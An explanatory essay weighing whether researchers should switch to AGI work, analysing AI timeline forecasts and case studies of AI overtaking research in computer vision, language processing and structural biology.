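# Leaving one's research field to work on AGI: whether AI timelines are short enough to justify the switch

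## The question and the argument behind it

Researchers outside artificial intelligence (AI) who expect machines to match people at research within a few years must decide whether to continue their present work or leave it to work on AI. A conversation with a graduate student in this position prompted Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2025), a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, to give the August talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*. Early in the conversation, the student expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about three years, but later described a plan to finish the PhD in another couple of years, take a postdoc, and then see what faculty positions were available. Sohl-Dickstein thought the student believed in AGI when talking over beers but forgot about it when planning a life. He urged his audience to base their plans on what they actually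 believed.

By the student's timeline, AGI would arrive about a year into the postdoc, but that alone does not make the plan foolish. Three years was presumably a best guess, so AGI might well come later, and a doctorate may help someone get a job at an AI laboratory as much as at a university. Universities may also keep hiring after AGI exists, and Sohl-Dickstein allowed that there might still be tenured professors for centuries. Whether the student should have changed course depends on several separate beliefs and on what the student meant by AGI.

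### Terms

AGI here means AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, but others define it differently. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told his colleague James Manyika that he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He proposed testing this by training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, means a "digital worker" that could do almost any job a person can do virtually. A machine might do most office work for years before it passed Hassabis's test, so two people who both expect "AGI by 2030" may expect quite different things.

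Sohl-Dickstein called the definition of AGI "almost an irrelevant question". He compared AGI to a flying machine that glides 100 metres one year and 180 the next, then stays up for a minute, then for an hour under control. People could argue at length about which of these counts as flight, and a few years later nobody would care. This is a fair point about history, but it is less helpful to someone halfway through a four-year project, because those few years of argument are most of the time that matters to their decision.

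Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. The term describes an effect rather than an ability, as AGI does, so either could arrive before the other. A narrower system might transform medicine, and a fully general one might spread slowly because of cost or law. Hassabis expects the two to arrive close together. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, he estimated that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed.

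An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. The student's three years is a single point from such a distribution. A master's student at the University of Amsterdam gave slightly more detail in *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, estimating something like a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 15 years. That estimate doesn't specify how the other half of the probability is spread. A person who gives real weight to AGI arriving many decades from now, or never, has an indefinite timeline, and can also believe there is a substantial chance of AGI within five years.

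A career decision depends on the researcher's overtaking date, which is when AI starts to do that researcher's own kind of work better and more cheaply. This date may come before AGI. Sohl-Dickstein recalled that people at leading universities once spent entire careers designing features for image classifiers by hand, until larger models trained on more data made that work irrelevant. The date may also come after AGI if the work requires manual tasks, instruments or patients. Sohl-Dickstein's prediction covered anything a person can do in front of a computer or in a paper notebook, which includes nearly all of pure mathematics but excludes much of field biology.

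Sohl-Dickstein also gave an example of how an overtaking date affects a project. Someone works extremely hard on a problem for two years, by which time a machine can do the whole project in three days. If that person had done nothing for two years and then asked the machine, the result would have arrived three days later, so two years' labour made it available only three days sooner. He concluded that researchers should prefer targeted projects in fairly large collaborations, so as to finish quickly. He accepted that this discourages open-ended exploration, which he found "horrifying".

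### What counts as working on AGI, and how big the switch is

"Working on AGI" can mean building it, which includes capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more able. It can also mean safety research, which aims to keep AI systems under human direction and prevent them from doing serious harm. Or it can mean governance, which covers the laws, institutions and agreements under which companies and states develop AI and share what it produces. Much of what Sohl-Dickstein recommended to his audience did not involve building AGI. He described safety research as still quite a small field, without even a consistent list of the risks. He said governments were desperate for people with deep technical understanding but had trouble getting them because the work is political and stressful, pays less and leaves no time for research.

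The reason to switch depends on the kind of AGI work a person has in mind. Someone who wants the scientific benefits of AGI early has a reason to build it. Someone who fears AGI has a reason to work on safety or governance, and may think that another able builder makes things worse. Not all builders want AGI as soon as possible. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that, given a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it arrived perhaps ten years later. Specialised systems would have provided medical and scientific benefits in the meantime.

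Switches also differ in size. The largest is to resign and leave the old field for good. A researcher with a permanent post may be able to take a year or two of leave with the right to return, or try working on AI one or two days a week. The smallest switch is to stay in one's discipline and apply it to AI. Sohl-Dickstein told the neuroscientists in his audience that they already knew how to study thinking systems and should apply that skill to AI models. He counted interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, as a kind of neuroscience, and thought statistical physicists, psychologists and economists could also study models using their own disciplines. He said he was recommending this partly "selfishly", as his employer builds such models.

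One listener asked what would happen to the question of how brains learn so efficiently if all neuroscientists took this advice. Sohl-Dickstein replied that models use more energy per word than a brain alone would, but less than a whole person does, and he encouraged research on making them more efficient. He didn't answer the question about brains, and even the smallest switch would leave fewer people studying it.

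Using AI tools within one's own field is different from leaving it to work on AGI. A physicist who uses AI to model the inside of a fusion reactor is still doing fusion research, although AI for science came first on Sohl-Dickstein's list of projects that excited him.

Timelines can also affect which route someone takes into AGI work. The Amsterdam student was already in AI and intended to do safety research, which meant a PhD of four or five years. A shortened timeline made engineering attractive because it needs much less training. The student therefore had to compare the value of one more engineer in about a year with that of one more researcher in five or six years.

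### The five premises

The argument for leaving one's field rests on five premises.

1. AI that does research as well as skilled people comes soon.
2. That AI will do the work of the researcher's own field.
3. The results the researcher finds now are therefore worth less.
4. The researcher can add more to AI than to the old field.
5. The cost of moving is smaller than the gain.

If all five premises are true, the researcher should switch to AGI work. If one is false, part of that conclusion usually still holds, and which part depends on which premise is false.

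If AI of this kind does not come soon, researchers have no need to hurry into the field, or to fear that machines will redo a decade of their work before anyone has used it. AI may still be the better field for some of them for ordinary reasons, and they would have time to train for it properly. Whether it will come soon is in dispute, because current forecasts differ widely.

The second premise can be false even if the first is true. AGI might arrive in three years and still do little for a subject that depends on slow experiments or on access to people and places. In that case, the researcher could not conclude that the field is about to become obsolete. A general worry about AI might still be reason enough to work on safety, but that reason would apply equally to people in other jobs, such as lawyers and nurses.

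The third premise may be false even if machines will overtake researchers soon. A treatment discovered this year helps patients this year, whatever machines discover later. Research results can also help train AI. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, on about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades, and Hassabis and Manyika say this was just about enough data. AI made those old results more useful. If the third premise is false, staying in one's field is not a waste of effort, even for someone whom machines will soon overtake. Whether it is false depends largely on how one values a discovery, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a discovery's value lies in having it sooner than it would otherwise have come.

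Without the fourth premise, the researcher can conclude only that their present work is losing value, not that work on AI would be worth more. The value of switching depends partly on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work if the person had not taken the job. A researcher with little to add to AI might do better to stay in their field and choose different projects. Sohl-Dickstein's advice on choosing projects suits such a researcher. He favoured foundational data sets and experiments that are hard to repeat, and told researchers to ask whether a project would have a high impact on the day they finished it.

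The fifth premise mostly determines how big a switch to make. Moving means years of retraining before doing useful work in the new field, lost income and standing, and work left unfinished. If these losses outweigh the benefits of resigning, a year's leave may still be worth taking. Sohl-Dickstein argued that if AI makes every career uncertain, nobody can avoid some risk, so a person who gives up the safe option gives up less than it seems. This argument has some force for a student with no post, but less for a tenured professor, whose job may well continue after science no longer needs it.

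The first and fifth premises are also in tension. If AGI is nearer, the old work looks less durable, but there are fewer years to make up for the time spent retraining. If AGI were three years away, a four-year doctorate in machine learning started now would end a year too late. Short timelines therefore favour people who can be useful in AI almost immediately, while longer ones give everyone else time to retrain but weaken the reason to switch.

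### Where the idea comes from

The expectation that machines will take over discovery is more than sixty years old. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, set it out in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With much more money, one could reach the level of a baby, and with a little more, that of the baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would develop explosively from there, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". An editor's note to the chapter raised an early objection to the second premise, suggesting that people might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields because they draw clues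 from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

The better-known version came three years later in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make". In the same sentence, Good made this conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the condition in full.

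Hassabis planned his career around this idea. When he pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010, the business plan was to solve intelligence, by which he meant building AGI, and then use it to solve everything else. Physics had been his favourite subject at school, but he explained in the conversation McDowell published that there were too many big questions for one lifetime, so he decided to build tools that would help the best scientists with all of them. The company started with a couple of million dollars. After it joined Google in 2014, IBTimes UK reported that Hassabis compared the company, which had more than 100 research scientists, to the Apollo programme.

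Hassabis relied on the fourth premise, that he could contribute more through AI than through any one science. He had no near date for AGI in mind that would make physics pointless, and he said he would have spent his life on AI even if the company had failed. The graduate student faces a different argument, because the prospect of AGI arriving soon adds time pressure.

That prospect has since become part of ordinary career advice. In April 2025 Todd published an essay asking readers whether they should quit their jobs to work on risks from AI, arguing that AI could be accelerating science within five years. The view was still far from a consensus that August, when Harvard announced Sohl-Dickstein's talk and a stranger emailed him to call the abstract "batshit crazy". In April 2026 he was invited to speak on the same topic, with the same talk, at a workshop on science after AGI at the machine-learning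 conference ICLR (Sohl-Dickstein, 2026). Mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, have also faced the choice.

Good also guessed a date for all this, 1978, which he offered "for what it is worth". He allowed that he might be wrong altogether and that machines might stay merely very useful for retrieving information. Hassabis said in 2026 that he believed AGI was only a few years away.

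## How soon AI might do a researcher's work

Two people can agree on the median date for AGI and still need different career plans. Suppose two postdocs each think there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2038. One is almost sure it will come between 2036 and 2040, so she can begin a five-year project and expect to finish before AGI arrives. The other thinks it could come next year or next century, so his project might be obsolete before he finishes it, but he might also retire before AGI arrives.

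Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues for thinking in ranges in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He uses a forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast is by Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of such AI by then. His median is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

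Ord also broke this forecast down by US presidential term. It puts the chance of expert-level AI arriving at 28% during the current term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after that, which leaves 24% for all later terms. Anyone who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three. Ord thinks the median, "four years", is a bad summary because most people would take it to mean between three and five years.

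Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, meaning AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years and about a one in five chance within five years. He gave the same median in a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, adding that he couldn't rule out nine months. Part of the eight-year gap between his median and Kokotajlo's comes from their definitions, since Ord's requires AI to be changing the world and Kokotajlo's requires only that it be capable enough.

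### What each forecast predicts

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, also forecasts an earlier milestone, the automated coder. It is reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They also moved their forecasts for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's January median for expert-level AI was December 2030, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, so the April change puts it at roughly mid-2029.

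In August the AI Futures Project added a forecasting method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The simple version subtracts 1 from the uplift, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are that AI now makes these programmers twice as fast, the remainder doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

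The inputs are rough. Some of the evidence for the doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today's uplift, based on a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do by themselves. Starting from 1.04 with the same doubling time would delay the automated coder by about two years. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the group's full model was overconfident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%.

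All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A law that slowed development or a war that cut off the supply of chips would delay progress, so a person planning a career should expect somewhat later dates.

Two other dates fall in 2028. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, though it would be no great surprise if the company missed it. In the same month Exame, a Brazilian magazine, reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers, who wrote that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. An automated coder or AI researcher would matter directly to people in computing, but a cell biologist might still have years of work that neither could do, even if both arrived on time.

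Public forecasters give later dates for broader abilities. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In 2020 the median had been about 50 years away. In July 2026 the medians for two separate Metaculus questions were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second question requires some robotics, as the system must be able to assemble a complicated model car. AI could overtake mathematicians at their research without being able to do this.

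The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of predicting world events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) summarises the institute's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms professionals in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. In spring 2026 the panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median year, assuming this happens, was 2050. People often quote that date without the condition. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and an overall median some years later.

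AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. But when the latest survey asked when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports both of the latest medians. AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart. The gap was even wider in the 2023 survey, for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports medians of 2047 and 2116.

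The question about tasks is more relevant to someone choosing a career. A machine that does every task better than people also does that person's research better, so AI should overtake them at research no later than it overtakes people at all tasks, and probably earlier. The survey has other weaknesses. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. About 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to decide whom to invite.

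Forecast dates also depend on the method used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, reports central estimates in the 2030s from both prediction markets and models that extrapolate the computing power used to train AI. The large surveys of researchers gave later dates.

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% of the researchers thought AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it within three to five years. Because the sample is so small, these percentages are only a rough guide to what the field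 believes.

On 8 October, the investor Nathan Benaich released his *State of AI Report 2026*, which ends its predictions with "AGI 2027". He didn't define AGI, and Lee asks how anyone will be able to judge the prediction a year later. Of his ten predictions from the year before, Benaich counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. On 19 November, Defense One published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, under a headline that quoted experts as saying superintelligent AI "may" arrive as soon as next year. Ord could agree with that and still keep his median of 2038, because "may" only means that an earlier arrival is possible.

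### The trend behind the short timelines

Much of the case for short timelines rests on METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI model completes 50% of the time, or 80% in a stricter version. In January 2026, METR's figures showed the 50% horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland use estimates between these two, of 4 and 4.5 months.

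Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI's progress. In April the longest 80% horizon was about an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's median predictions for the end of the year as 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Benjamin Todd, who scored such forecasts in October, found that AI had already reached three hours in April. The experts gave AI an even chance of managing eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the superforecasters expected this by 2028.

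How soon AI could complete year-long software tasks depends heavily on the doubling time. A working year is about 2,000 hours, a little over nine doublings from three hours. If the task length doubles every four months, AI would complete year-long tasks 80% of the time by mid-2029. If each doubling takes seven months, it would do so in autumn 2031. A doctoral student starting now would finish between those dates.

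This trend alone is not enough to predict when AGI will arrive. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that level on the 50% measure. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of that horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 impressed him, and the AI Futures Project accepts that any finite horizon may be too short. Forecasters also disagree about whether the doubling will speed up, which can greatly change the predicted date.

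The tasks are also narrow. Programmers can often check quickly whether code works, while a historian's argument or an experimental design may take months to judge. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of work. Experienced workers evaluated how well AI did more than 6,000 text-based tasks taken from American job descriptions. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Abilities improved steadily across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If the trend continues, AI will do most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030, at what the paper calls minimally sufficient quality. Original research usually has to be much better than that, so this is weaker evidence for research than it looks.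 The steady improvement does suggest that many researchers will notice AI gradually taking over parts of their work before it takes over the whole.

Progress could also speed up if AI starts to do most AI research. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report gives 18% for a scenario in which AI already outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Since only 18 people answered, the figures mainly show that these forecasters would doubt such an acceleration even after a large advance in AI research.

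People who work on AI disagree about this too. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, so they may know more, but they also have a stake in their companies' success.

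### Why it could take longer

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the trends above will eventually level off, and AGI will require a different kind of system. According to TechBullion, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AGI is about a decade away because current AI agents are not close to general ability.

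In the Cybernews survey, 52% of researchers also thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, yet about two-thirds thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least 18% held both views, so some of those who think a breakthrough is necessary also expect it soon. It is hard to predict when a breakthrough will happen, so a researcher who believes one is needed has a reason to spread the probability of AGI's arrival over more years, which is different from adding ten years to the median.

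Two other sceptics point to what AI has done so far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denied in September 2026 that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI. The same month, the writer Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was and argued that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat. Naam's objection is stronger against forecasts in which AI is already speeding up its own development than against those that only assume recent growth will continue. Marcus called a 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", but Todd lists that forecast among the few that turned out well.

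Ord expects a delay even if AI becomes extremely intelligent, because it would still lack experience. He told Wiblin that such a system might resemble a brilliant new graduate, who is the best applicant for any entry-level job but whom a company wouldn't make its chief executive. Some of the missing knowledge comes only from watching events unfold, and extra copies of the system can't speed that up. Ord guesses that the gap between high intelligence and senior-level work could be anything from six months to 20 years, depending on the job, though he allows that pooling the experience of many copies could shorten it. For a researcher whose expertise consists largely of proofs or code, the gap may be near the bottom of that range.

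### Should disagreement make a forecast broader?

Ord argues that people should respond to lasting expert disagreement about AI timelines with a broad probability distribution. His first reason is that many well-informed people, from different fields and with different evidence, disagree. Someone with a narrow range has to believe that almost everyone outside it is mistaken. Ord thinks that if those people are equally well placed to judge, their view will turn out to be the better one about half the time.

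Ord's second reason is that many of these experts have broad distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a lot. All three were answering the same question, so differences in definition can't explain their disagreement. Ord suggests that averaging the three forecasts is a reasonable approach. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

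A defender of short timelines can reply that the experts are not equally reliable. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

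The surveys of AI researchers also did badly. In December 2024, the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to verify it fully. This record is a reason to give those respondents less weight than the forecasters who came closer.

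This reply justifies moving the whole distribution earlier but does little to narrow it. Todd was scoring predictions about benchmarks, company revenue and the use of AI at work, and someone could predict all of these well and still be wrong about when AI will replace a scientist. He also agreed with most forecasters that there would be no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there haven't been. Advocates of short timelines have changed their own dates too. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 in about a year and a half, then moved about a year and a half earlier in April 2026. If he had given a two-year range at the start, he would have had to abandon it.

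A better argument for concentrating the probability of AGI in the next few years comes from 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, which points out that progress depends on rapid growth in computing power and research staff. Training computation has been growing about fourfold a year, which takes an ever larger share of the economy. 80,000 Hours expects this growth to run into limits around 2028 to 2032, so AGI will probably come before then or take much longer. This supports a high peak in probability in the near future, followed by a long tail, because the wait could be decades if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

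The first premise therefore has a substantial chance of being true, but it isn't safe to assume. Ord's forecast puts the chance of transformative AI within the next five years at about one in five, and Kokotajlo's puts the chance of expert-level AI in that time at better than even. The record of recent forecasts favours earlier dates than those in the large surveys, but even Kokotajlo is not certain that AGI will arrive by 2031.

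### From a median to a yearly chance

To compare AGI with the risks and delays of an ordinary project, it helps to convert a median into a chance per year. The simplest way is to assume that the chance is the same every year. If that chance is p, the probability of going n years without AGI is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. At the median, m years from now, this probability is one half:

(1 − p)^m = 1/2, so p = 1 − 2^(−1/m).

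The same assumption gives the chance of AGI within any number of years, which is 1 − 2^(−n/m).

| Median | Chance per year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 16% | 41% | 58% | 82% |
| 12 years | 6% | 16% | 25% | 44% |
| 50 years | 1.4% | 4% | 7% | 13% |

The first two medians match Kokotajlo's and Ord's, as Ord reported them in 2026. The third suits someone with an indefinite timeline, who should still allow about a one-in-eight chance that AGI will arrive within a decade.

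A constant yearly chance is easy to use, but it misrepresents both forecasts. With a 12-year median, it gives a 16% chance of transformative AI within three years and a 0.3% chance that transformative AI takes more than a century. Ord gives 10% for each. Kokotajlo thinks there is a 10% chance that expert-level AI is more than 25 years off, but the constant rate reduces this to about 1%. A researcher who relies on the table will therefore worry too much about the next year or two and prepare too little for a long career without AGI.

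In Kokotajlo's forecast, the yearly chance that expert-level AI arrives, if it hasn't already, rises and then falls. Ord divides the forecast into presidential terms, and his figures imply a chance of about 10% a year until January 2029, about 15% a year during the next term, and about 10% a year in the one after. This is roughly what one would expect if computing power kept growing quickly for several years and then grew more slowly.

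A constant rate also leaves out what a researcher would learn by waiting. Someone who starts with a four-year median and sees no AGI for ten years would still have a four-year median. With Kokotajlo's distribution, the expected wait gets longer. If expert-level AI had not appeared by January 2033, 37% of his original probability would remain. Only 13 percentage points of that would fall in the following four years, and the new median would be later than 2037. A researcher using these numbers to plan a career would do well to recalculate them every year or two.

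## What it means for AI to make research obsolete

Researchers who accept the second premise often say that AI will make their work obsolete, which can mean four quite different things.

1. AI overtakes a project. Anyone could get the same result at about the same time, and far more cheaply, by waiting and asking a machine.
2. A skill loses value. AI does one step of the research so well that being good at that step no longer counts for much.
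3. A field's central question closes. Specialists accept an answer that is good enough, and further work on it adds little.
4. A job disappears. Nobody will pay a person to do the work any more.

AI can make a researcher's project, main skill, central question or job obsolete, and each loss calls for a different response. A student whose project AI is about to overtake needs a new one, perhaps in the same laboratory. Someone whose main skill is losing value can often learn another without leaving the field, and someone whose central question has been answered can usually find a related one that is still open. Only losing a job forces a researcher to leave. All four losses could happen at once if AI overtakes human researchers on a single date, but in fields where AI has already taken over a large part of the work, they have happened separately.

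### Hand-designed image features

Sohl-Dickstein recalled hand-designed features such as particular arrangements of edges and corners. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, instead learned its features from labelled images, and researchers soon stopped designing features by hand. He used this example to explain the "bitter lesson", which he urged his audience to keep in mind when choosing projects.

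The phrase comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argued that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, and if it were, adding human knowledge would be a good way to improve a system. But far more computing power becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. A researcher could finish a project with the best system in the world and see a simpler one beat it a few years later.

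AI overtook these researchers' projects and made their main skill nearly worthless, but it didn't end computer vision. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) argued in *A Better Lesson*, his reply to Sutton, that human ingenuity was still necessary because people designed the structure of the new networks and put together the labelled images. A vision researcher could learn to do either without changing field.

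### Language processing after ChatGPT

Natural language processing, the study of how to make computers handle human language, changed much faster. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers about the change. Chris Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 on the topics of his recent students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce a student's five years of work in a month. When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI saw many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappear in a day. The linguist Thomas McCoy said that ChatGPT eliminated "entire types of research", whereas a rival's paper often eliminates a single project.

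Students who had already started their dissertations had to change direction, and some formed support groups. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, knew nobody who quit, though he saw some "quiet quitting". Callison-Burch said having tenure helped. The AI company Hugging Face laid off part of its research team. Nazneen Rajani, who worked there, said her manager advised those who remained to choose between building large models and training them to follow instructions.

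Rajani later founded a company. Sam Bowman left a professorship for Anthropic, and Julian Michael now works on AI alignment, the part of safety research that tries to give AI systems the right goals. Others stayed in the field but changed what they studied. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India became interested in making models suit Indian cultures as well as Indian languages, and Beltagy's institute built an open model that outsiders could study. Christopher Potts of Stanford used to study whether sentences express positive or negative emotion, a question he said had become peripheral. Anna Rogers, of the IT University of Copenhagen, was "not concerned", because she doesn't think anyone has solved language.

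Journalists chose these people to interview, and nearly all of them still have good positions in research or the AI industry. Someone who gave up on research in 2023 would be harder to find. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, tracked the 3.7 million authors with at least two computer-science papers since 1990. They classified each author, year by year, as working mainly on AI, systems or theory, and counted 918,862 changes of category. About 54% of these were moves into AI. The people most likely to move were in mid-career and had published more work than about 80% of their peers.

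These figures don't show how many people moved because AI had overtaken their work. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, so the field would have attracted many people anyway. The method can also count someone as having moved after a year with one or two AI papers. Still, the figures fit with Quanta's interviews, which found that most people moved to closely related work. A language researcher who joined an AI company already knew how to train neural networks, which a historian or a botanist would have to learn.

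### Structural biology after AlphaFold

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. One shape can take months or years to determine and cost about $100,000. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicted shapes with almost the accuracy of experiments, and in July 2021 DeepMind put hundreds of thousands of predictions online for free. John Moult, who co-founded the blind contest that tests such predictions, said that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem.

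Scientists kept determining structures experimentally after AI could predict them, which is evidence against the idea that AI makes people redundant whenever it can do their main task. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), the economists Hill and Stein counted the experimental structures deposited in the field's public database from 2017 to early 2024 and found no decline. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also continued to publish such structures at about the same rate. For over 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period, biologists had collected the data after the predictions came out, so they weren't just finishing old projects.

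AI had taken over one step of the research and made another easier, since the biologists had started using AlphaFold in the experiments themselves. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out its shape from the pattern of scattered rays. This is easier if they can start from the known structure of a similar protein. By early 2024, when researchers used this shortcut for proteins with no close relative of known structure and reported what they started from, it was an AlphaFold prediction in more than half of cases.

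Experiments remained useful partly because AlphaFold's predictions are imperfect. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which it significantly misplaced about 10% of the protein building blocks it was most confident about. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need the shape the protein takes when a drug is attached. A later version of Hill and Stein's paper included a survey of structural biologists. Only 6% trusted predictions enough to skip experiments always or most of the time, according to *What Was AlphaFold?*, a post by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a professors' group that is very critical of AI companies.

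Hill and Stein also raise a less flattering explanation. Many of these scientists have tenure and years of training in one technique, so they may keep using it after it has stopped being worthwhile. Hill and Stein think publication in leading journals is evidence against this. It is to some extent, but the reviewers are often structural biologists too. We can't tell from output alone whether the extra structures were worth the resources spent on them.

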